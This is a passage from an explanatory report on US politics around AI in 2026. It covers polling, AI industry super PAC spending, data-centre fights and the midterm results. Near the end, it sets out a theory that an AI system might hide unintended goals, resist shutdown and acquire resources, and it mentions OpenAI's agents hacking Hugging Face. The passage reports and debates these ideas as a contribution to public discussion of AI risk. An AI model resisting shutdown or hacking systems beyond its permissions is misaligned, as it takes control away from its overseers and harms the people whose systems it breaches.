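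So about one person in seven shifted towards faster development after hearing the argument. The test was one-sided, because it included no warning about what might go wrong if both countries raced. Even so, two-thirds of respondents did not choose the fastest option. Fox News got a similar result in December 2025 with a question that mentioned China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 registered voters chose careful development to manage the risks, and 2 in 10 chose rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

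In AP-NORC's September poll, just under half of adults said competing with China should be an extremely or very important aim of American AI policy, while about 8 in 10 said the same of keeping AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

None of these questions describes the situation that worries Trump, in which American companies stop and Chinese companies carry on. Support for a pause might fall a lot further if a question did, because 74 per cent of Americans in the 2024 survey did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI. The figure was 82 per cent among Republicans and 66 per cent among Democrats. Many people who want AI to slow down may therefore doubt that the treaty Sanders proposes would achieve it.

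### Whether Republicans and Democrats worry about the same things

Majorities of both parties often give the same answer, but Democrats are more worried on nearly every measure. In May, the parties were close on whether AI was moving too fast, according to an earlier Economist poll (YouGov, 2026). The table lists that poll alongside later results.

| View | Democrats | Republicans | Reported by |
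|---|---|---|---|
| AI is moving too fast (May) | 77% | 68% | YouGov |
| AI is developing too quickly (September) | 76% | 54% | Labow |
| The risks of AI are very serious (September) | 53% | 29% | YouGov |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | The Brighter Side of News |
| Highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment (July) | about 67% | about 40% | Ramakrishnan and Sanders |
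| Data centres should have to use clean energy (July) | about 80% | 56% | Ramakrishnan and Sanders |

Between the first two rows, the gap between the parties grew from 9 points to 22, which could mean that Republicans became less worried over the summer. That would make sense, because voters often follow their party's leaders, and Democrats were sponsoring a pause while Trump was calling the fears a hoax. But YouGov and AP-NORC recruit people differently and used different question wording, so the change may not be real. Gallup (2026) found Republicans moving in the other direction. Their trust fell from 41 to 35 per cent over the year, the largest drop of any group, though they were still the most trusting.

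AI still divides the parties less than most subjects. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, called this "particularly striking" in a release from the Annenberg Public Policy Center. He thought either party could gain by convincing the public that it had the right approach.

The two sides agree most on jobs and human control. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans told AP-NORC that the government should give high priority to protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the AP that he could picture self-driving trucks on Interstate 35 all day and night. Gallup found that 79 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 per cent in 2025.

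The parties differ most on the environment and on competition with other countries. A data-centre developer who promised solar panels, for example, might win over Democrats worried about pollution but annoy Republicans worried about farmland.

### Using AI while disliking it

Americans have been using AI more while growing more worried about it. In a Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) from March, 51 per cent had used AI tools to research something they were curious about, up from 37 per cent in April 2025. The share who had used them to analyse data rose from 17 to 27 per cent, and one in five had asked for medical advice. The share who had never used AI tools fell from 33 to 27 per cent.

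Much of this use is light. In February, an Economist poll by YouGov (2026) found that 63 per cent of Americans had used AI but only 23 per cent used it regularly. In the same poll, 58 per cent trusted AI little or not at all, which means that many users must have had little or no trust in it.

These habits do not contradict the polls on regulation, since people can use a chatbot and still resent the industry behind it. If they gave it up, they would lose something useful without saving anyone's job. Some people use AI because they fear competition for jobs. Gedeon Kebede, a 21-year-old computer science student in Ohio, told the AP that he felt pressure to use it to remain a competitive job applicant, despite his concerns.

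People who have used AI tend to view it less negatively. YouGov (2026) found in March that 47 per cent of Americans expected AI to have mainly negative effects on society, while 16 per cent expected mainly positive ones. Among people who had seen others use AI but had never used it themselves, 62 per cent expected mainly negative effects. Trying AI may reassure people, or people who dislike it may refuse to try it.

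Young adults are more likely than older people to have used AI, yet Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who expected it to reduce jobs rose from 62 to 75 per cent in a year. This suggests that familiarity alone does not remove the worry, so companies that hope more use will end the opposition may be disappointed.

### How much AI matters to voters

Salience is how much an issue affects voters' choice of candidate, as distinct from which side of it they take. Almost everyone may favour safer bridges, for instance, without anyone choosing a candidate because of them. Polls measure salience best when they make people choose between issues, because otherwise respondents can call every issue important.

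Few voters considered AI a top issue before September. In The Argument's poll, only 6 per cent named it as one of their top two issues. Even among the 27 per cent who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, only about 2 in 27 did so, hardly a higher rate than among voters in general. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that in April just 6 per cent of senior congressional staffers expected AI or data centres to be among the three most important issues for voters, compared with 93 per cent for the cost of living.

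The assembly and the alarm of September did not make AI a leading issue in the campaign. In early October, 84 per cent of registered voters told the Pew Research Center that the economy was very important to their vote (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). At the end of the month, the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran topped Gallup's list of issues (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). On election day, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, leaving about 3 in 10 for all other issues.

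AI ranked last in Cygnal's post-election survey, with 1 per cent naming it as the issue that drove their vote. The drop from The Argument's 6 per cent does not prove that interest fell, because The Argument let people choose two issues and the pollsters may have offered different lists. In AP-NORC's September poll, 10 per cent of adults said they had used or planned to use AI to help decide whom to vote for.

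Exit polls seem to show something different. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. Both findings can be right, because a voter can have several major factors but only one or two top issues. Data centres are also nearer and easier to picture than AI in general, so a person who cares about one proposed nearby may not think of it as an AI issue.

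A large majority may change little if few people vote on the issue. In a congressional district with 100,000 voters, for example, 64,000 might think AI is moving too fast while only 1,000 base their vote on it. If those 1,000 would otherwise have split evenly, but 800 now support the candidate who promises strict rules, her margin grows by 600 votes, or 0.6 percentage points. That could decide a very close race, but in most districts a politician could ignore it, especially if a donation from the industry would pay for advertisements about an issue that more people vote on.

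Party loyalty weakens the majority further. Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026) found that in July, 42 per cent of registered voters thought of their vote for Congress as a vote against Trump and 22 per cent as a vote for him. These people would have needed a strong reason to switch parties over AI. The CBS exit polls found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, but most still voted for Republican candidates. Most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats, and CBS concluded that the opposition had helped the party. But many of those opponents were already Democrats and would have voted the same way anyway.

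A poll in which few voters name AI as their main issue may understate its influence on how people vote. Someone who is angry about her electricity bill, or afraid that software will replace her, may tell a pollster that her main issue is the economy. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told the Newsweek webinar that voters felt the world was moving faster and "less and less in their control", and were not angry about one particular thing AI was doing.

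Neither party has the public's trust on AI. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23 per cent trusted Democrats more to handle it, 21 per cent trusted Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither. Thirty-one per cent approved of Trump's handling of AI. Voters who trust neither party on AI have little reason to choose between them because of it, so the issue could become more important if one party took a clear and popular position. Cygnal's respondents might welcome such a position. When the firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, people put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

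An issue's low priority among voters matters much less when they vote on it separately. A voter who cares most about grocery prices can still vote against a data centre without giving up anything else. In November, the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local contests.

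## Pressure on elected officials over money from AI companies

Few Americans choose candidates based on AI, but politicians might still suffer politically for taking the industry's help. Even a candidate who ignores the polls may worry about an opponent's advertisement naming the billionaires who want her elected. Several left-wing writers think anger at AI is making ties to AI companies a political liability, or that it should.

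The New Republic reported in April, in its article about Sanders, that many Democrats were wary of criticising AI because they might look hostile to business and find it harder to raise money. Faiz Shakir, a political adviser to Sanders, told the magazine that the industry had let everybody know "they're coming after you". For the same reason, the magazine gave the national moratorium on data centres little chance of passing. But two Democratic governors with presidential prospects, JB Pritzker of Illinois and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, were retreating from their early enthusiasm for data centres. Shakir said they had "underestimated the public anger".

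So legislators were keeping quiet because they feared donors, while governors were acting because they feared voters. This may be because governors court developers and sign tax breaks, so residents know whom to blame for a nearby data centre. Few constituents, however, notice when a member of Congress fails to support an AI bill.

The Common Dreams column of 21 September offered Democrats a choice between populism and big money, and asked whether they would "continue to succumb" to the money, which assumes they already have. Heer (2025) made the same accusation in The Nation nine months earlier, writing in *Corporate Democrats Are Foolishly Surrendering the AI Fight* that voters wanted the party to get tough on the industry while its leaders followed the money. Reich similarly assumes that politicians spare their donors.

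Some of the money supports regulation, so the choice is less clear than these writers suggest. A Democrat can promise strict safety rules and receive help from a network that Anthropic backs. A voter whose main worry is safety might welcome that, but an AI populist has reason to distrust both sets of donors, since both are rich people trying to decide how the government treats their industry.

### How AI money reaches politics

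Federal law bars corporations from giving money to candidates for Congress, but their executives and employees can each give a few thousand dollars. Much larger sums go to super PACs, which buy advertisements for or against a candidate but cannot legally coordinate them with the candidate. Super PACs must name their donors to the Federal Election Commission, whereas politically active nonprofits usually do not have to. Companies also pay lobbyists to meet legislators and suggest wording for bills, whoever wins.

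Even super PAC money can be hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes an investigation by The Intercept, which found that the largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

The AI networks copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an investigation by The Intercept (Sledge, 2026), explains that the method is to build an enormous fund, punish candidates who favour unwelcome rules, and reward allies in both parties. Most of the effect comes from the threat. If a group with $30 million spends $3 million to defeat one legislator, it can still afford nine more campaigns of the same size, and hundreds of legislators know they could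 be next.

Molly White, who runs Tech Influence Watch, a tracker of the industry's political spending, thought a major purpose of the super PACs was "sending a message to other candidates". She told NPR in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that a single junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law.

Voters' anger can counter that threat only if someone finds the spending in the official filings and tells voters about it in a form they will remember. It helps to connect the money with something voters already dislike, such as higher power bills. Some voters then have to change their vote, or at least the candidate has to fear that they will.

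An elected official can respond by refusing the money, changing her position on AI, attacking the donors herself or saying nothing. She can return an executive's cheque, but she can't refuse an advertisement that a super PAC buys without asking her. The pledge that Humans First promoted therefore could not keep out the largest sums, because a candidate who signed it could only ask super PACs not to spend money on her race.

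### What the two networks raised and spent

Leading the Future began in August 2025. According to Sataua (2026), in the Fortune article *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who gave $25 million together. The group wants light regulation and a single national standard for AI. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, described its aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. The group's Think Big super PAC supports Democrats, and its American Mission super PAC supports Republicans.

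Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards and also has an arm for each party. In February, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action (KERA News, 2026). The company barred the use of its money on elections, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million of his own. The restriction may matter less than it appears to, because Anthropic's funding for the nonprofit's policy work frees other donors' money for campaigning. Both networks accept some rules for AI, including protections for children online. They disagree most about whether Congress should override state laws.

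Totals for the two sides vary. In April, Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but a tally of federal filings that NPR used in June showed just over half as much. The affiliates may account for part of the gap. Pro-industry groups had outspent sceptical ones by less than three to two, according to a Newsweek analysis, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). The table combines these figures with others from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

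| What the figure counts | Amount | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| All AI super PACs, 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million | Sataua |
| Both networks, primaries only | $50.7 million | Sledge |
| Pro-industry groups, direct spending on candidates by late October | over $29 million | Rouhandeh |
| Sceptical groups, by late October | $21 million | Rouhandeh |
| Leading the Future, general election | about $10 million | Stan |
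| Leading the Future, money left after the election | just over $20 million | Stan |

Newsweek's two figures add up to about $50 million, well short of $79 million, probably because the trackers count different groups. None of the totals includes lobbying, which companies report separately.

### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law that requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. When he ran for Congress in 2026, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Their combined spending was nearly 30% of what AI super PACs spent on congressional races that cycle. Other outside groups brought the total above $40 million, making the race the most expensive House primary of the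 year. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, a fellow state legislator.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode AI, thinks the attacks helped Bores. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Bores told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noted that the race was not a simple win for super PAC money.

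Calvin's explanation is plausible, but his group campaigns for AI safety, and favourable advertising could also have raised Bores's support. Public First spent $15 million on ads for him, nearly twice what Leading the Future spent against him. Few state legislators have so much advertising to make them known to voters. Without polling on why his new supporters moved to him, there is no way to tell how many resented the attacks and how many had simply learned who he was.

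Lasher's positions make the result even harder to interpret. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, campaigned on AI safety and supported a moratorium on data centres. Voters who wanted strict rules for AI could choose either man, so the outcome doesn't show that the electorate rejected such rules. It also doesn't show a backlash against the AI industry's spending, since the industry's main target lost. Calvin found it remarkable that Leading the Future had said nothing to celebrate the result.

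A legislator thinking of sponsoring an AI bill could conclude from the race that the industry may spend $8 million to end her career, but that people who favour regulation may spend even more to save it. The prospect of that support weakens the industry's threat, though it depends on other donors rather than on public anger.

Sledge suggests that this one primary may have persuaded the industry to become less visible. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races and still held $34 million. Just 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) had suggested that the biggest spending might come later.

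Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public despised the data centre build-out. That could well explain their caution. But spending in safe seats also makes sense for a group that cares little about which party wins, because the candidate is almost certain to reach Congress and may remember who helped. Primaries also have fewer voters than general elections, so the same advertising money can have a larger effect.

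### Candidates who attacked AI money and candidates who took it

Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah, made the AI industry's money an issue in his campaign. The White House had pressed him to drop a bill on AI transparency, but he kept defending it and criticised super PACs and "tech oligarch money", as Axios put it. He won his state Senate primary in June and plans to keep working on AI laws there.

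Fiefia's victory shows that a Republican can defy the industry and Trump's White House and still win. It's weaker evidence that voters chose him for doing so, because a state legislative race can depend on local loyalties and issues unrelated to AI. Axios concluded from the June results only that challenging the industry "isn't proving politically toxic". A candidate could believe that and still accept the industry's money, because it's a weaker claim than saying the money is toxic.

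In another Utah race that day, however, Representative Blake Moore won without opposing the Stratos project, a huge proposed data centre that had drawn anger over its size and use of water. His challenger, state legislator Karianne Lisonbee, had tried to make his position on the project a central issue. Moore stressed the importance of data centres to national security and said local people should have a say over water.

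Several candidates who accepted help from Leading the Future did well earlier in the year. Before the Texas primary in March, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the advertisement called him a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI, only technology investment that would help "defeat China". Gober won the nomination. In Illinois, the network spent over $1.1 million on Melissa Bean, a former Democratic congresswoman who defeated a progressive opponent in her primary, according to Common Dreams. Cryptocurrency and pro-Israel groups also supported her.

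Many voters may not have known about the AI money, so these wins don't prove that they were content with it. Gober's advertisement would have told them almost nothing about it. But the wins show why a donor might keep AI out of its own message, and why opponents need to tell voters about the connection for it to do any damage.

*AI is the Democratic Party's Next Villain*, an analysis of campaign fundraising emails, found that only 0.7 per cent mentioned AI, triple the share a year earlier. Republicans were following the same trend slightly behind Democrats. The analysis concluded that AI populism had not arrived but might be coming. Fundraising emails go mainly to people who already support a candidate, so they are a better guide to what excites donors than to what sways undecided voters.

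### Elizabeth Warren and the pause

Warren backed a pause on advanced AI on 16 September, the day after the assembly. Her move closer to Sanders is consistent with growing pressure on politicians, but it is weak evidence that money from AI companies had become a burden. She had already called for a tax on AI, so she was not breaking with allies in the industry.

She also had little to fear from voters that autumn, since Massachusetts had re-elected her in 2024 and her seat is not up again until 2030. She might have wanted to lead opinion in her party, or the events of the summer might have convinced her. Once some of the companies themselves had called for a slower pace, a senator could back a pause without seeming extreme.

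A more telling case would be a legislator in a close race who had taken help from Leading the Future, then endorsed a pause after an opponent publicised the connection.

### The Ratepayer Protection Act

On the day of the assembly, Curi wrote that AI was placing new pressure on Washington to act. The next day, the House of Representatives passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3. The bill concerns who pays when the electricity grid needs new equipment to supply data centres. Utilities usually spread such costs across all their customers, so a data centre can raise the bills of families who never use it.

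The assembly could not have caused the vote. *House committee approves data center energy bill* (Davidson, 2026) had reported the committee's approval, by 52 votes to 0, on 21 July. Politico's *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers* (Portuondo and Davidson, 2026) reports that Republicans in close races then pressed their leaders to bring the bill to the floor. The lead sponsors, Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, were among their parties' most vulnerable incumbents. Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026) cites an August survey by the University of Massachusetts in which 65 per cent of respondents, and 52 per cent of Republicans, said they would oppose an AI data centre in their community. This is good evidence that voters' anger influenced what Congress spent its time on.

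Congress's response was mild. The Ratepayer Protection Act would require states to consider a federal standard under which data centres cover the full cost of the new generation and transmission they need, but state regulators could reject it. Speaker of the House Mike Johnson's *House Republicans Pass the Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026) nevertheless says the legislation would "ensure" that the companies, not families, are responsible for the costs. It also credits House Republicans with the bill, although nearly every Democrat supported it.

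Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the senior Democrat on the Senate's energy committee, called the House's ratepayer protection bill "basically a voluntary structure". He had introduced his own bill to make large technology companies finance the grid equipment they need. The three members who voted against the House bill, Summer Lee, Rashida Tlaib and Delia Ramirez, were progressive Democrats, some of whose allies had complained that it was too weak. *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026) cites analysts at ClearView Energy Partners who thought the bill would mostly reinforce what states were already doing and was unlikely to pass the Senate before the midterms.

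Representatives could also support the bill without defying the industry. It would write into law parts of a voluntary White House pledge that more than 300 utilities, large technology companies and others had already signed. Evans told the House that the United States needed more data centres to compete with China. A representative could therefore vote for the bill, tell angry constituents that she had protected them, and keep the goodwill of companies that wanted to build. Heinrich's proposal would be a harder test of willingness to defy the industry, because it would impose costs on the companies whether or not a state agreed.

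Changing position does not always end the attacks. Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio who sponsored the Senate version, had welcomed data centres as the state's lieutenant governor, and his Democratic opponent, Sherrod Brown, kept reminding voters of it. Groups sceptical of AI spent more against Husted than against any other candidate. In late October he was still 2.6 points behind in an average of polls, so his record apparently hurt him more than the new bill helped.

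### The November results

AI money most clearly became a problem for one candidate, Darline Graham of South Carolina. She filled her late brother Lindsey Graham's Senate seat in July and said in an August debate, "We need to build data centers." American Mission and Building the Future, a super PAC that favours data centres, spent $4.8 million supporting her. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and built a website with that name.

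The group Government That Works then paid for a television advertisement telling voters that data centres were "bankrolling her campaign, so they get no regulations". Newsweek has described it as a dark money group, meaning that it does not disclose its own donors.

Graham lost by more than four points in a strongly Republican state. The table gives Sataua's figures for how she and other candidates backed by the AI networks did in four competitive races.

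| Race | Candidate and spending in support | Aim of the network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (R), $4,801,981 | Light regulation | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana, 1st district | Aaron Flint (R), $590,428 | Light regulation | Lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| Florida, 25th district | Jared Moskowitz (D), $259,574 | Light regulation | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Florida, 25th district | Scott Singer (R), $857,426 | Stronger safeguards | Lost, 46.4% to 51.5% |
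| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (R), $274,485 | Stronger safeguards | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

Stan reported that Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That description fits South Carolina and Montana but not Florida, where Leading the Future's candidate beat Public First's, even though Public First's network gave its candidate more than three times as much support. Party probably mattered more in that race than which network was helping, since Moskowitz was a Democrat and Singer a Republican.

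Party may also explain much of the wider pattern. Most Republicans whom either network supported lost, in an election that gave Democrats control of Congress. Pro-industry groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, so their overall results were likely to suffer if Republicans did badly. Newsweek scored members of Congress on their data-centre records, from 1 for sceptics to 5 for boosters, and Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. A swing against Republicans would therefore look almost the same in the results as a swing against supporters of data centres.

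The summary of the TIME article *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) says anger over data centres helped fuel the Democratic victories. The 40 local votes against data centres and the exit polls make some effect believable. But the local votes were on data centres, not on politicians' donors. Graham had publicly supported data centres, so she might have lost votes over that position even if no super PAC had spent anything on her. Andrews also campaigned on lowering costs, ending the war and fixing healthcare, all of which mattered to more voters than AI did.

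Gioino (2026), in *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'*, reports that Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races. AI money may have suffered because voters were angry at wealthy elites in general. But a proposed wealth tax in California was trailing in the count, which would be surprising if hostility to billionaires had decided everything. Greg Abbott, the Texas governor, also lost, despite having a campaign fund of $106 million and having restricted some data centre projects.

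A better way to measure the damage would be to compare Graham with Republicans in similar states who held the same views on data centres but received no AI money. If she did several points worse than they did, after allowing for her short time in office, the money would be a likely reason. Even then, the effect might depend on an opponent as determined to publicise the money as Andrews was.

Some people in the industry doubt that the spending works, including Sam Altman, who said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Companies that agree could spend less on politics or put more into lobbying, which gives opponents much less material for television advertisements. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million for the next primaries, where a candidate like Gober can benefit from advertisements that don't mention AI.

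## Whether the left should work with the nationalist right

Leading the Future supports candidates in both parties, so people who want stricter rules for AI have a practical reason to seek allies in both. Sanders and Bannon had no alliance in September 2026, and parts of the left thought they should never form one. Some objected to Bannon, others to warnings that AI could end humanity, and the unions disagreed about data centres.

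### The case for working together on one issue

Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but Trump can veto any AI restrictions they pass, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Unless he changes his mind, strict AI rules will therefore need many Republican votes. Legislators who vote together on AI can still oppose each other on everything else, as Ron Paul and Sanders did while they campaigned to audit the Federal Reserve.

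Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, made a conservative version of this case in December 2025. In The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, he recalls fighting Sanders's plans for health care and a Green New Deal, then being surprised to read a Sanders essay on AI that he could have written himself. Both men feared the power of technology elites, the loss of privacy, and automation that could displace nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. Kendal concludes that when a socialist and a free-market conservative "diagnose the same disease", the symptoms are usually too obvious to ignore.

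This would be better evidence if the two had reached their views independently, but they may have read the same forecasts. Their agreement also doesn't extend to most policies. Kendal is reluctant to call for new regulation and fears control by governments as well as companies. He wants developers to build protections for free speech, due process, privacy and equal treatment into AI systems. He complained that Sanders had offered no policies. Sanders has since proposed a new federal department and a tax that would take half the stock of the largest AI companies, and Kendal seems unlikely to support either.

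The two could probably agree on a privacy law or a rule requiring companies to disclose what data they collect. Kendal is not a nationalist like Bannon, so a progressive could work with him on such a bill without allying with Bannon.

### Whether a shared platform helps the far right

Joseph Kishore attacks the assembly in detail in *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026), published on the World Socialist Web Site. The site belongs to a Trotskyist organisation that opposes both the Democrats and the Republicans. Kishore argues that appearing beside the far right makes it respectable and weakens the opposition to Trump. He adds that FLI, which organised the event, takes its money from the billionaires the speakers denounced.

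Kishore calls Bannon a fascist and says Sanders and the union leaders were "politically legitimizing" him and others like him. The others included Amy Kremer, whose earlier group organised the Washington rally of 6 January 2021 that preceded the attack on the Capitol, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, who has promised to deport immigrants by any means of transport, even "starships". Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, spoke from the same platform. According to Kishore, Sanders and Bannon appeared back to back, and Max Tegmark introduced them in nearly identical language.

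People who trust Sanders may see a senator, a physicist and a union president treat Bannon as a reasonable partner on AI, and then take him more seriously on immigration or elections. Supporters of cooperation reply that agreement on AI does not require agreement on other issues. That is true of policies, but Kishore is worried about reputations, and people who come to respect someone on one subject usually take him somewhat more seriously on others.

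Sanders could also gain influence with Bannon's listeners, who might pay more attention to his views on wages and billionaires. Bannon had already worked in the White House, so he did not need the assembly to make him known. A poll of each man's supporters before and after the event could have shown who gained more.

The need for Republican votes is a better reason to work together on bills than to appear together in public. Sanders did not have to share a stage with Blackburn to vote for her 2025 proposal to protect state AI laws. Bannon has no vote in Congress, so appearing with him helps only if his followers then put pressure on Republican legislators. No Republican legislator had publicly backed Sanders's moratorium or his superintelligence bill by the time of their launches, so the left has so far gained little for the risk to its reputation.

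Kishore's claim about Trump is weaker. He says the shared platform is meant to "disorient and demobilize" the opposition, but Sanders called the president's ignorance of AI "truly embarrassing", which a speaker with that aim would hardly have done. Seven weeks later the Democrats won control of Congress, and CBS News found that opposition to data centres had helped them. There is no obvious sign that the assembly discouraged their voters, though they might have done even better without it.

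A narrower version of the claim is more convincing. Bannon blames technology companies for Trump's unwillingness to regulate AI. If progressives accept that account for the sake of unity, they excuse the president for his own decisions.

### Who pays for the Future of Life Institute

Kishore writes that Elon Musk launched FLI with $10 million in 2015. Musk did give that amount, but FLI was founded in 2014, and the money was for a research programme on keeping AI beneficial, as Galef (2015) announced in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*. FLI now refuses donations from all AI companies, including Musk's SpaceXAI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*. The old gift is awkward because Sanders has attacked Musk by name, but it does not show that Musk pays for FLI's campaigns today.

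Most of FLI's wealth came from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Kishore values Buterin's 2021 gift at about $665 million. Buterin gave Shiba Inu tokens, a joke cryptocurrency he had received unsolicited. He expected FLI to sell them for $10 million to $25 million, but it got roughly $500 million, according to *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (Malwa, 2026).

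FLI says that Buterin has no role in its decisions. This is believable because he has publicly complained about its turn to political campaigning, which he fears could lead to "authoritarian" outcomes. He would not need to do so if he controlled the institute. He also doesn't fit well among the "oligarchs" Sanders and Bannon attacked, since he made his fortune in cryptocurrency and does not run an AI company.

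One donor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, does take part in FLI's decisions. He has been on the board since the beginning and is now one of five directors. He also led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, so Kishore could have made a stronger case with him than with Buterin. FLI says Tallinn follows the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million on grants to charities and $5.8 million on media and outreach. In 2024 it spent about $17 million, according to an earlier edition of its *Finances*. Individual and new donors gave it $85,000 that year, or 0.5 per cent of its spending, and its endowment covered most of the rest. FLI says the endowment guarantees its independence. The endowment does make FLI independent of the AI companies, but it also lets FLI pay for a national campaign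 whether or not many people support it.

Kishore is therefore right that fortunes made in technology fund FLI, but wrong to suggest that most of those fortunes belong to the men its speakers denounced. Even if they did, the speakers could still be right about AI.

Kishore's most damaging claim concerns Nya Dagbladet, a Swedish publication that he accuses of spreading antisemitic conspiracy theories. In 2022, he writes, FLI offered a grant of $100,000 to a foundation that the publication had created. VICE World News also reported the offer, which Tegmark blamed on a failure of vetting. FLI says in its *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023) that it sent a letter of intent in August 2022, discovered the outlet's extremism in further checks, and rejected the proposal that November. It paid nothing, and it turned the foundation down before any journalist asked about the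 grant.

FLI said it had taken Nya Dagbladet for a right-of-centre, anti-establishment newspaper and was open to funding media from across the political spectrum. The episode still has some bearing on the assembly, because a similar openness later led FLI to host Bannon. FLI says it would never knowingly support a racist or antisemitic group, but an organisation that invites nearly everyone needs to check its guests carefully.

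### Whether warnings of catastrophe help the companies

Other critics on the left are less troubled by Bannon than by what Sanders says about superintelligence, which they call "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word in 2021 for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". They argue that a critic who warns that AI could kill everyone is repeating the companies' own claim that their product is immensely powerful. Muldowney (2025) made this charge in December 2025, well before the assembly, accusing Sanders of "platforming boosterism" in *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom*.

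The British writer Richard Seymour made the case at length the day after the assembly, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He does not doubt that Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, was sincere. He thinks the fear helps the industry anyway, because researchers can tell themselves that careful people must build the technology before reckless people do, and because investors hear that a machine able to destroy humanity must be worth an enormous amount of money.

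Seymour also rejects the theory behind the warnings. According to that theory, training could give an AI system a goal that its makers never intended. The system would then have reasons to hide the goal, stop people from switching it off and acquire more resources, because doing so would help it achieve almost any goal. Seymour replies that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat has. In his view, researchers label a regular pattern in its behavior a "goal" and then mistake the label for a real cause that could produce further goals, such as self-preservation.

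This is a reasonable objection to stories in which an AI system secretly plots against humanity for years, but it is less reassuring about accidents. A faulty thermostat can overheat a house without any intention, and OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face whether or not they had goals in Seymour's sense.

In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Jacobin, 17 September), Phillips (2026) accepts that the technology industry exaggerates. He cites the fortunes spent on cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and earlier predictions of doom, such as the fear that tiny robots would turn the world into "grey goo". But he notes that the boy who cried wolf did eventually meet a wolf. He argues that people should look at the evidence each time, because false alarms make them slower to respond to a real danger.

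Phillips's evidence is that many of the people warning about AI don't sell it. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has warned about risks to the banking system, and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government agency, now concentrates on cyberattacks and catastrophic risks. The industry's self-interest can't explain these warnings. They don't show that extinction is likely, since a banking crisis is a very different disaster. But Phillips claims only that advanced AI could be far more dangerous than the critics of criti-hype admit, even if it never threatens the whole species.

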